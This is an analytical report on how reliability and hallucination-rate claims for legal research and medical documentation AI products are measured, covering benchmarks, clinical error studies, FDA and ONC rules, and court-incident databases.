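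Thomson Reuters dropped Casetext's claim that CoCounsel does not make up facts, and in its later marketing it tells users to verify everything. In an early announcement, it had said "we avoid" hallucinations but also advised lawyers to check the sources. The legal publisher vLex replaced a passage headed "Safeguarding against hallucination" with the principle "Trust but verify." The startup UnlikelyAI had "hallucination-free" at the top of its home page in mid-2025 but later removed it.

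Some vendors seem never to have claimed that their products were free of hallucinations. LLRX found little evidence of such a claim from Harvey, one of the earliest legal AI companies. Harvey said only that it had reduced hallucinations, and in October 2024 it published a benchmark on them. Legora also appears to have been cautious, though few archived copies of its site exist.

Customers also hear claims outside these pages, in training sessions and sales calls that web archives do not record. One lawyer who got into trouble over a brief said that the vendor Eve had assured his firm during training that it had safeguards to minimize hallucinations.

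In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), Dahn argued for "errors" or "inaccuracies" instead of "hallucination," which people often take to mean only fabrication. This change would make claims clearer if vendors then counted the errors. Thomson Reuters now calls its standard "Fiduciary-Grade AI," a phrase that Ju uses in *Redline comparison for AI legal research at small US law firms* when comparing the company's product with its rivals. That phrase is harder to test than "hallucination-free," which was false by Stanford's definition but which a researcher could check by looking for a counterexample.

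Telling customers to "trust but verify" is more honest, but it also leaves them with the work of checking. A lawyer who has to read every cited case saves less time than the advertisement may suggest, so vendors should subtract checking time from the time savings they advertise.

### Tests of newer products

The products in the Stanford study are obsolete, so its percentages don't measure the error rates of what vendors sell today. Thomson Reuters released a new version of CoCounsel in August 2025, and LexisNexis renamed Lexis+ AI to *Lexis+ with Protégé* in February 2026. LLRX calls people who still cite the study against vendors "foolish and cringe."

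Legal research products still make errors. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the Westlaw and Lexis assistants often cite cases that do not support the stated principle, and in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel. Neither report gives an error rate, and most informal comparisons don't either. For example, the law librarians in LawNext's *In AI Smackdown, Law Librarians Compare Legal AI Research Platforms* (2025) tried three products on only three research scenarios.

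*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of tools for one specialized task, surveying the law of all 50 states. LexisNexis had advertised such surveys "in minutes," and Thomson Reuters had promised "comprehensive reports." The test used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state lets its agency deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits. The researchers took the correct answers from a survey that US Department of Labor lawyers spend six months compiling.

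Westlaw's tool got 58 percent right and the Protégé tool in Lexis+ AI got 64 percent. Westlaw's tool found 91 percent of the state laws that existed but also reported many that did not exist. The Lexis tool reported few nonexistent laws but found only 29 percent of the real ones, so a lawyer who relied on it to list every state with a certain rule would have missed most of those states.

The Lexis tool's answers also depended on how many states the researchers selected at a time. When they selected three instead of all 50, 12 of 24 answers changed, and accuracy rose from 66 to 83 percent. LexisNexis therefore could not support a single accuracy figure for both settings.

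One reason for caution is that the researchers were also testing STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped build, and it came first with 83 percent. They then found that the government's answer key had missed 135 laws that STARA had correctly identified. Correcting the key raised STARA's score to 92 percent, but they did not rescore the commercial tools. The corrections could have raised Westlaw's score to at most about 66 percent and Lexis+ AI's to about 68, so the ranking would not change. Another reason is that Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters per question, which forced the researchers to cut most of the background that they gave the other tools. That limit is part of the product, but a customer with a simpler question might not notice it.

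### A score of 80 percent

The testing company Vals AI has compared legal products with lawyers. According to Vals AI, its first report, in February 2025, tested CoCounsel, Harvey and two other products on seven tasks, such as summarizing documents, but not on legal research. For Vals AI's October 2025 *VLAIR* report on legal research, law firms including Paul Hastings and Reed Smith wrote 200 questions with model answers. Vals AI put the questions to three specialized products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions without generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it.

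The products scored 78 to 81 percent for accuracy, and the lawyers scored 71 percent. ChatGPT did as well as the specialized products on accuracy but scored six points lower on the quality of its sources.

Graders gave each answer up to three points for accuracy. A fully correct answer earned three, a substantively correct one with minor errors or omissions earned two, and one that reached the right conclusion with serious flaws earned one. A score of 80 percent therefore does not necessarily mean that one answer in five was wrong. A product could earn that score by answering 80 percent of questions perfectly and the rest completely wrong, or by answering 40 percent perfectly and making minor errors in the other 60 percent. A vendor that wants to state an error rate needs to know how many answers received each score.

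The comparison with lawyers also needs care. The lawyers wrote shorter answers, which often lost points for leaving out parts of the model answer. But they received fewer zeros than the products, so they were less often completely wrong or unable to give an answer. When Vals asked about remedies for a sale through an unlicensed broker in California, the lawyers understood that the question concerned securities and scored 100 percent, while some of the products answered as if it concerned real estate. The products scored 80 to 100 percent on a question about whether the FTC has jurisdiction over nonprofits. The lawyers scored 18 percent, largely because they did not explain the exceptions.

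The questions probably gave the products more help than many lawyers' questions do, because each named the jurisdiction to search. Vals did not allow follow-up questions. On the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores were 14 points lower on average.

Alexi announced that the report established it as "one of the most dependable enterprise-ready AI platforms" for legal research (Alexi, 2025). Alexi scored 80 percent for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, according to LawNext. Alexi could fairly advertise that score and say it was higher than the lawyers', but the report does not compare Alexi with the products most lawyers use.

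### Errors per statement and per answer

In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) measured both rates on the same answers. They tested eight systems, none of them commercial products, on 317 questions about European data protection law (the GDPR) and a national civil code in French. Each system combined one of four language models with one of two search methods. They split each answer into separate claims and counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or did not support it. They then repeated the test with 142 questions that an outside legal expert wrote.

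These are the results for GPT-5 with a keyword search:

| Questions | Claims per answer | Hallucinated claims | Answers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, original set | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| Civil code, original set | 7.5 | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| GDPR, expert's set | 5.2 | 7.2% | 22.5% |
| Civil code, expert's set | 4.9 | 11.8% | 33.8% |

On the original GDPR questions, a vendor could report that 98.5 percent of the system's claims were supported, even though one answer in five contained an unsupported claim. Half of those answers had only one unsupported claim, which a lawyer could easily miss among 17 supported ones.

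Das and colleagues conclude that the main patterns held up on the expert's questions. The broad ranking of models did, since the small Llama model was usually the worst, but the error rates were far less stable. GPT-5 with keyword search had the lowest error rate per answer on the original civil code questions, and its rate was four times as high on the expert's questions. GPT-4 with the other search method had a rate of only 8.5 percent on the expert's questions, so a vendor that had picked its system using the original set would have picked badly for the expert's.

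The results depended on the search method as well as the model. On the original GDPR questions, switching GPT-5 from keyword search to embedding-based search raised the share of affected answers from 20 to 36 percent.

The absolute figures are not reliable enough to quote as error rates for legal AI in general. Das and colleagues report a broader rate and a stricter one that counts only contradicted claims. The stricter rate should never exceed the broader one, but in several cases it does, which suggests that the two measures do not use consistent labels. Das and colleagues list expert review of the labels as future work.

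### Consent, contracts and timing

Researchers who study commercial products have less freedom than Das and colleagues, who were not testing anyone's product. LexisNexis' terms of service prohibited automated access, which is one reason the Stanford team pasted in its questions by hand and stopped at 202. Small samples are partly a result of vendors' contracts, so a vendor that dismisses a study for its size should be ready to allow a larger one.

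Vals avoids this problem by asking vendors for permission, and it tests most products through an API. In return, vendors can withdraw before publication. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reported that LexisNexis withdrew from every task in the first study except legal research. Vals then moved legal research into a separate report, and neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part in it. vLex agreed to take part but withdrew, telling LawNext that the benchmark was not designed for enterprise AI tools. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took the test but kept its results private.

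When vendors can withdraw, the published average is hard to interpret. Suppose four products score 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent, and the makers of the two weakest withdraw. Readers then see an average of 85 percent instead of 75. Each published score is still correct, but the report no longer represents the market fairly. Vals also discloses that at least one participant was its customer. Blind grading limits how much this could bias the scores, but it doesn't affect which vendors take part.

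Vendors have a fair complaint about delay. The Stanford team finished testing Lexis+ AI on April 22, 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version later that month, before the study came out. The journal version followed a year later. Vals collected its answers in July 2025 and published in October, and some companies told Artificial Lawyer that three months was long enough to make the scores meaningless. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of research on legal AI, adds that studies appear slowly and measure different tasks, so a buyer cannot combine their results to identify a trend.

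A vendor that says a new version has fixed a problem needs evidence for that claim. Pfeifer told LawNext that the April upgrade had addressed many of the issues in the Stanford study and that he "would expect even better performance." LexisNexis could have tested that expectation by running the published questions again on the new version, along with new ones in case its engineers had fixed only the errors that Stanford reported.

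Large law firms can run their own tests. Magesh and colleagues note that Paul Weiss, which has more than $2 billion in annual revenue, evaluated Harvey but published no results. Small firms have to rely on what others publish, and they would learn more if vendors agreed to publication before seeing their scores.

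## Clinical studies of medical documentation and advice products

Errors in AI-written medical notes are harder to find than errors in legal citations, which a lawyer can check by reading the case. A doctor who signs a note at the end of a clinic session has little to check it against except memory, unless the clinic recorded the visit. Published error rates therefore depend heavily on who looked for errors and how strictly.

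Vendors sell three main kinds of medical documentation and advice product. An ambient scribe drafts the note from a consultation's audio, a summarizer condenses a patient's existing record, and a question-answering product answers clinicians' questions about what the medical evidence supports. To support a reliability claim, a vendor should compare a scribe's notes with what the doctor and patient said, a summarizer's output with the patient's record, and a question-answering product's answers with the evidence available on a stated date.

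Even a good reference, such as a recording of the visit, can contain errors. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* studied simulated visits in which interpreters made 20 errors. One scribe carried 11 of them into its notes, and another carried 12. On these points, the notes matched the recording but were wrong about the patient.

An omission, such as a missing penicillin allergy, can hurt a patient as badly as a fabrication, such as an invented diagnosis. Omissions are harder to count because someone has to decide what the note should have contained.

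### Counting errors sentence by sentence

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, which has its own note-writing product. They ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, usually changing the prompt or workflow, producing 450 notes.

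Fifty doctors checked the notes against the transcripts and were paid £5 per note. Two doctors reviewed each note. They marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it, and a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript as an omission if the note left it out. An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician with more than 20 years of experience settled disagreements.

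| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in notes | 49,590 in transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors, as a share of errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues emphasize that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major. But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. The omission rate also looks low because it is calculated over every sentence in the transcript, presumably including greetings and small talk that no note should contain. On average, there were about eight major errors of either kind per ten notes.

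These figures do not describe a product because the totals combine prompts that worked with prompts that failed, and one of the 18 experiments used clinician-written notes. When GPT-4 had to list the facts in the transcript before writing, its 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations, compared with 9 under a simpler prompt. Of the two best versions, one had one major hallucination and ten major omissions in 25 notes, and the other had two major hallucinations and no major omissions in 25 notes.

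Although the 25 notes had no major omissions, the true rate could still be as high as 11 percent of notes. The researchers compared each new prompt with earlier ones on the same consultations, so the prompts that performed best may work less well on other consultations.

Asgari and colleagues conclude that the best versions of the software made fewer errors than human note-takers, citing an earlier study in which different graders found one error and four omissions per human-written note. When Asgari and colleagues graded clinicians' notes themselves, the notes had slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's but fewer omissions. These results only weakly support the claim that the software is more reliable than a doctor.

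### Grading severity

In a plain error count, a wrong birth date and a missed allergy carry the same weight. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe with a camera got 46 of 2,160 details wrong in simulated medication histories. Nine of the errors were wrong dates of birth. In another, the scribe recorded no known allergy for a patient who was allergic to prawns.

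After sorting errors into "major" and "minor", Asgari and colleagues placed the major ones on a risk grid adapted from medical device safety. The grid combines an error's likelihood with the worst consequence it could have. Likelihood runs from "very low" (under 1 percent of notes) to "very high" (over 90 percent), and consequence runs from a brief, minor injury to one patient up to the deaths of several. The possible death of one patient rates as "major", one step below the top. Because risk depends on both measures, a rare error that could kill may rank alongside a common one that could only cause inconvenience.

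The grid is sensible, but 25 notes are too few to use all of it. A single error in 25 notes is already a rate of 4 percent, so the researchers could not show that an error belonged in the "very low" category. To show that, they would have needed about 300 notes without that error.

### Several scribes on the same consultations

In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (2025), Anderson and colleagues played 14 simulated visits to five digital scribes and scored the notes against a list of what each should contain. They also graded errors on a harm scale from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) and rated the notes' overall quality on PDQI-9, a standard questionnaire.

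| Scribe | Items wrong or missing | Items missing | Errors per note graded 2 or higher for harm | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 13.3% | 2.6 | 35.0 |
| B | 23.2% | 17.9% | 1.9 | 38.4 |
| C | 22.1% | 17.3% | 1.4 | 39.4 |
| D | 23.3% | 18.7% | 3.0 | 35.5 |
| E | 46.1% | 34.1% | 6.2 | 32.3 |

Scribe A made the fewest errors overall, but Scribe C made the fewest harmful ones and had the best quality score. With only 14 visits, some of these differences could be due to chance. Scribe E was clearly the worst. Its notes were little more than half as long as the others' and left out a third of what they should have contained.

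Quality scores are a poor substitute for error counts. An outpatient trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, compared 18 pairs of AI and clinician notes. The AI notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6, mostly because the AI notes were more thorough and better organized. The AI notes scored slightly lower on accuracy. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* rated the notes from six primary care scribes "good" or "excellent", although all six scribes left out information.

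Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *One note in three*. They put 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial scribes and got 565 notes. Claude Opus 5 searched the notes for possible errors. Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then reviewed each of the 5,898 candidates that seemed important, with instructions to reject any they defensibly could. A third model settled disagreements.

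After this screening, 31.3 percent of notes still had at least one confirmed error (95 percent confidence interval 27.0 to 35.6). The models confirmed 618 findings, but many were duplicates. By one estimate, the findings represented about 265 distinct errors, or roughly one for every two notes.

Some of these errors could have hurt a patient. One doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note recorded half that dose. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note listed an aspirin allergy. Hospital staff who believed the note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Two of the scribes also included physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls.

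The scribes had no access to patient records, which in a hospital might have supplied names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8 percent.

### How much the reviewer's standard matters

Fox and colleagues then measured how much their result depended on their method by applying different standards to the same candidate errors in 115 of the notes.

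| Reviewer and instruction | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|
| Opus 5, told to reject if defensible | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, told to reject if defensible | 54.8% |
| Opus 5, told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected | 96.5% |

A vendor could therefore truthfully report that 28, 55 or 97 percent of these notes contained an error. Changing only the instruction made Opus 5 accept more than eight times as many candidates.

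Blind checks by physicians did not settle which standard was right. One physician upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors and another upheld 12 of 12, but they also accepted all 13 rejected candidates that the researchers had mixed in. Either the strict standard throws out many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree with whatever they are asked to check. The researchers say they cannot tell which from their data.

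This may explain much of the disagreement between studies. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed checklist for research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies in which reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47 to 61.6 percent. Only two of those studies tested a system on data from an outside institution, and only one analyzed risks to patients.

### What each study design can measure

Simulated consultations let researchers give every product the same material and check the notes against a transcript. Real visits are longer and messier, so an AI scribe may do worse in a clinic. Other studies use real patients but measure accuracy less directly.

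| Design | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated consultations | Errors against a known transcript | The difficulty of real visits |
| Review of past records | Errors in summaries of real cases | Facts that the record itself omits or gets wrong |
| Randomized trial in clinics | Effects on doctors' time and experience | Accuracy, unless someone audits the notes |
| Doctors checking their own notes | Errors that doctors notice in practice | Errors they overlook |
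| Counting edits | How often doctors change a draft | Errors they overlook, and their reasons for editing |

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* used past records of 100 emergency visits to compare summaries by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the doctors' original notes. The summaries contained hallucinations and omissions, but the average error had little potential for harm. Doctors' notes are a reasonable reference for a summary of those notes but a poor one for a scribe that works from the conversation, because the scribe could be marked down for correctly recording something the notes got wrong. An audit in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to the study by Fox and colleagues, found 7 to 11 discrepancies with the transcript in each of 98 clinician-written notes.

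Randomized trials are the best way to find out whether a scribe saves time, but a large trial can be mistaken for strong evidence of accuracy. Fox and colleagues describe a trial in which Lukac and colleagues tested two products, including 48,349 visits with a scribe. They measured physicians' experience and asked about errors in a survey, but nobody audited the notes. A vendor could cite the trial for what doctors thought of the product, but not for an error rate.

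Doctors who check their own notes can at least compare them with what they remember of the visit. In a pilot by Taylor and colleagues, also described by Fox and colleagues, physicians reviewed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and found accidental omissions in 18 percent. This is close to the 15.4 percent of notes with omissions in the three-scribe test, but Taylor and colleagues thought their figure was probably an undercount. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports that clinicians at one medical group who audited random notes considered their scribe safe as long as they examined every note before submitting it. Their judgment covers the scribe and the clinician's review together, so a vendor quoting it should include that condition.

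### A test of medical advice

Question-answering products have the same two problems, invention and omission. In *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology*, blinded raters graded answers to 50 clinical scenarios. The answers came from two specialized systems, HopeAI and Myelo, and three general models, all now old.

The general model o1-preview had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3 percent, but raters considered only 36 percent of its answers mostly or completely comprehensive. For HopeAI, the figures were 5.3 percent and 74 percent. A doctor might well prefer HopeAI. The percentages imply three ratings per answer, or 150 per system, so the hallucination rates differ by only three ratings, five for o1-preview and eight for HopeAI.

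Myelo matched HopeAI's hallucination rate but gave comprehensive answers only 29 percent of the time. For hallucinations, raters recorded only whether an answer contained one, so an invented clinical trial counted the same as a trivial unsupported detail. Vendors of such products should report the share of answers that would have led to the wrong treatment.

### Why an unedited note may still be wrong

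Vendors can count edits to every note automatically, but a lack of edits suggests that a note is correct only if doctors notice errors. Some evidence suggests that they miss many. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study, by Bergman and colleagues, of AI notes from 385 consultations. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4 percent of the notes, while clinicians working without help found them in 6.2 percent. Some of the automated flags may have been false alarms, so this does not prove that clinicians missed three quarters of the errors. But the clinicians were looking for errors, and busy doctors doing paperwork may find fewer.

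Suppose a scribe drafts 1,000 notes and 200 contain an error. Doctors notice and fix 50 of those. They also change the wording of 30 percent of the remaining notes without affecting the facts.

| | Error fixed | Wording changed only | Unedited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with an error | 50 | 45 | 105 | 200 |
| Correct notes | 0 | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| Total | 50 | 285 | 665 | 1,000 |

The vendor could report that doctors accepted two thirds of the notes without changes. But 105 of those 665 notes, or 16 percent, contain an error, not much better than the 20 percent among all the drafts. Most of the edits have nothing to do with accuracy. If doctors became less careful, the vendor's figure would improve while more errors reached the patients' records. Participants at a workshop raised this concern with British regulators, describing clinicians who checked less as a product proved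 reliable.

Software is unlikely to catch everything the doctors miss. Fox and colleagues report that in their companion study, AI judges could usually tell notes with added or altered content from clean ones, scoring 0.79 to 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Scores for notes with omissions were only 0.50 to 0.63. The best method caught only 37 percent of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6 percent of clean ones.

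Fox and colleagues did not measure how many errors survive signing, and they call that the obvious next step.

### Which products the FDA reviews

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded certain software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a device. The FDA explains how it reads the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that replaced a 2022 version on January 6. The exclusion has four criteria, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and a summary by the CITI Program help explain. The software must:

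- not analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or similar patterns;
- work with medical information, such as patient data and trusted clinical references;
- support a clinician's decision without driving it;
- let the clinician understand the reasons for a recommendation.

The FDA previously objected to software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options, but the new guidance is more permissive. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency will now exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce the device rules, when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

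A product that gives an oncologist several treatment options, with its reasoning and sources, is probably outside FDA review. The same product offered to patients would generally be a medical device. Software that reads X-rays would generally be one too. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* advises companies to expect oversight if their software issues time-critical instructions or does not show its logic.

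An AI scribe that only writes down what the doctor and patient said makes no recommendation, so it is probably outside FDA device regulation too. A scribe that adds its own diagnosis is harder to classify. As of August 2026, the FDA's approach to generative AI in medical devices was still at the stage of a discussion paper open for comment.

A product falls outside FDA review because of what it does and how it explains itself, and none of the four criteria sets a maximum error rate. The fourth criterion relies on clinicians to judge recommendations for themselves, the same safeguard as having them sign notes. A vendor can say its product is not a medical device, but it should not suggest that the FDA has found the product accurate enough to go without review.

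### The end of the federal disclosure rule

Under a separate federal rule, hospitals received some information about how developers had tested their tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software. Since January 2025, developers of certified software that includes a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, have had to give users 31 facts about it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including the tool's intended patients, its training data, how the developer validated it and how well it performed. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

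ONC finalized the repeal of both requirements in October 2026, in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), effective December 28. As part of a broader deregulation, ONC had proposed removing 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria, but Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that it settled on removing 14.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened these "model cards" while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and federal nondiscrimination rules. Most commenters opposed the change, and the California Attorney General (2026) compared the card to a nutrition label. ONC is probably right that few doctors read the cards at the bedside, but the committees that choose hospital software had more time and reason to. Nonalgorithmic points out that many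 decision-support tools fall outside FDA review, which leaves only the nondiscrimination rules to cover them.

The repeal may make less difference for scribes. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the old definition, which covered technology that supports decisions by producing a "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis." A scribe that only drafts notes arguably produces none of these. The rule applied only to developers of certified software, so a separate company selling an advice app directly to doctors did not have to publish a card.

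### What a hospital has to go on

When no regulator has reviewed a product, a hospital mostly has to rely on the vendor's own tests, published studies and its own trial of the product. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs, has found few independent studies of how accurate AI note-taking tools, or scribes, are. These studies often omit the products' names, so a hospital choosing between two scribes often can't use them to find out which one records allergies the patient doesn't have. Anderson and colleagues call their scribes A to E, and Fox and colleagues call theirs A to C and could not identify the versions they tested.

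A hospital can use its contract to ask the vendor for the evidence. Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring the 31 facts at purchase and again with each model update. For an AI scribe, the hospital should also ask for the instructions that reviewers followed when they counted errors, because those could explain the difference between 28 and 97 percent.

The vendor could also run its current version on the public consultations that Fox and colleagues used. They released their prompts and software, and the model calls for all 565 notes cost about $530. A small run would not be enough to choose between similar products. The study's sample of 115 notes gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 20.5 to 36.6 percent, which is too wide to distinguish two scribes that are ten points apart.

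An audit of the hospital's own notes would be more relevant. With patients' consent, the hospital could record visits during a trial period, draw 200 signed notes at random, and have two physicians who did not write them each compare all 200 with the recordings. At ten minutes per note, they would need about 67 hours in total. If they found important errors in 30 of the notes, the estimated rate would be 15 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 11 to 21 percent, or somewhat wider if the errors clustered among a few doctors.

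## What incident logs and monitoring can show

Once a product is in use, customers find errors that no study looked for. Many vendors keep an incident log of the errors that people notice and report. A short log doesn't by itself show that a product is reliable, because it can also mean that few people check the outputs or that they fix errors without reporting them. Logs seldom record how many outputs the product produced, so vendors often can't use them to calculate an error rate.

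### Reported errors and actual errors

Suppose a legal research assistant gave 400,000 answers last quarter and customers reported 12 errors. That looks like 3 errors per 100,000 answers. But if customers report only one error in 50, the product made about 600 errors, or 150 per 100,000.

| Share of errors that users report | Errors made | Errors per 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12 | 3 |
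| 1 in 10 | 120 | 30 |
| 1 in 50 | 600 | 150 |
| 1 in 200 | 2,400 | 600 |

Chance matters much less than the reporting rate. The 95 percent confidence interval for a count of 12 is about 6 to 21, while the reporting rate could change the answer by a factor of 200. The vendor cannot work out that rate from the log.

Users can report only the errors they notice, and many do not check. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a Boston University experiment in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarizes academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex math. The warning made students more likely to check its summaries but had no significant effect on how often they checked its math. Reporting rates therefore probably differ between kinds of error, even among the same users. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things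 wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), researchers found that service workers skipped checking AI content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

Reports can also fall faster than errors. Suppose an upgrade cuts the assistant's errors from 600 to 300 a quarter, and users who now trust it more report one error in 100 instead of one in 50. Reports would fall from 12 to 3 a quarter. Going by the log, the vendor would announce a 75 percent improvement, although errors fell by only 50 percent.

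### From a court filing to a database entry

The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, documented one incident in unusual detail in *United States v. Farris* (2026). John Farris was appealing the longer sentence he received for a leadership role in drug trafficking. A staff member for his court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, uploaded court documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel, which drafted the brief. Howe worked on the draft for six hours and filed it, then used the same process for a reply brief. The judges became suspicious when they saw the first brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results."

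The brief contained three quotations that the judges could not find in the cited sources or anywhere else. It also said that the court had reversed a sentence increase in an earlier case, *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. Howe admitted that AI had produced the quotations and that he had not properly checked the draft. The court removed him from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline.

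The case later became entry 1572 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. *Incident 1572* (2026) lists Thomson Reuters as an alleged developer of the system and links to one report, a post about the decision on the website Reason. The editors dated the incident October 21, 2025, when Howe filed the first brief, but did not create the entry until July 6, 2026, so a law firm that searched the database in spring 2026 would not have found it.

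The decision is strong evidence that CoCounsel's drafts can reach a court with invented quotations attributed to real authorities, because the lawyer admitted it.

But one incident is not enough to calculate an error rate, because nobody has published how many briefs lawyers drafted with CoCounsel in the same period. The count also depends on whether it covers incidents or individual errors. The database has a single entry for three invented quotations and two misdescribed cases, and Howe repeated two of those quotations in the reply brief.

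The judges held Howe responsible because lawyers must check their filings whatever tools they use. They did not need to decide whether CoCounsel was defective, so the case also leaves open how to divide the fault between the product and its user. Their opinion does not describe the instructions CoCounsel received, any warnings it displayed or the draft before Howe edited it. A vendor that wants to learn from such incidents should keep the instructions, retrieved documents, product version and original draft, if its contracts allow.

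Sometimes an incident record does not even identify the product. *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026) lists 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in a brief to another appeals court. The lawyer named several legal databases as her sources, including two with generative AI, Casetext and vLex. The court concluded that she had used AI to write much of the brief but did not establish which product was responsible.

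### Counting court cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains the best-known log of AI errors in court, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions that discuss AI use more than in passing and find or imply that someone relied on hallucinated material, as well as some cases in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported a total of 2,334 cases on November 23.

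Before Charlotin started the database in spring 2025, such cases appeared two or three times a month, according to Fortune (2026), and by May 2026 there were about five a day. This increase does not show that AI products became less reliable, because the number of entries depends on how many people file AI-written documents, how often those documents contain errors, how often someone notices, how often the judge writes about it, and whether Charlotin finds the decision. If three times as many people filed AI-written documents and courts noticed twice the share of errors, the database would grow three times as fast even if the products' error rate halved.

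Courts seem to be paying more attention to lawyers' misquotations. Above the Law, a legal news site, notes that these almost never led to sanctions before ChatGPT. Case counts also vary by source. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in early June Charlotin's database had 1,058 US cases, while Lexis had put warning notices on 889 and Westlaw on 797.

The quarterly count of decisions has fallen this year, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin told Robert that this was largely because models and tools had improved. He may be right, but the latest figures are incomplete. In May he described a plateau of 350 to 400 decisions a quarter, but his first-quarter count has since risen to 462, probably because he kept finding older decisions. The database held 2,184 decisions on October 12, according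 to the legal data company Vaquill (2026), and had gained 150 more by the time of Robert's article. Only 117 decisions dated from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of those added were from earlier quarters.

The errors may also have become harder to notice. Elrod writes that false quotations and false statements of law attributed to real cases now often replace fake cases, which are easier to recognize. Such a shift would lower the count even if the products made just as many errors.

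A vendor should not advertise that its product is missing from the database, because entries often don't name the tool involved. Vaquill counted 587 US entries involving lawyers, and only 117 named a tool. About 57 named ChatGPT or a GPT model, and 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. These counts also don't show which products are more reliable, because a widely used product will appear more often than an equally reliable one with few users.

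Some logs also include cases that may not involve AI. Lee (2026) warns that the 100 entries in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases &amp; Fake Citations Tracker* include suspected and disputed errors. People without a lawyer account for 64 percent of the entries and lawyers for 18 percent, but Lee cautions that these shares do not establish which group makes errors more often.

### Reports to regulators

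US medical device manufacturers must tell the FDA when they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals have reporting duties too, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA warns against using these reports to calculate how often a problem occurs, because many events go unreported and the agency does not know how often people used the device.

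These duties apply only to medical devices, so they probably do not cover a scribe that only takes notes. The vendor of such a scribe could truthfully advertise that it had never filed an adverse event report, but this would not be evidence of the scribe's reliability.

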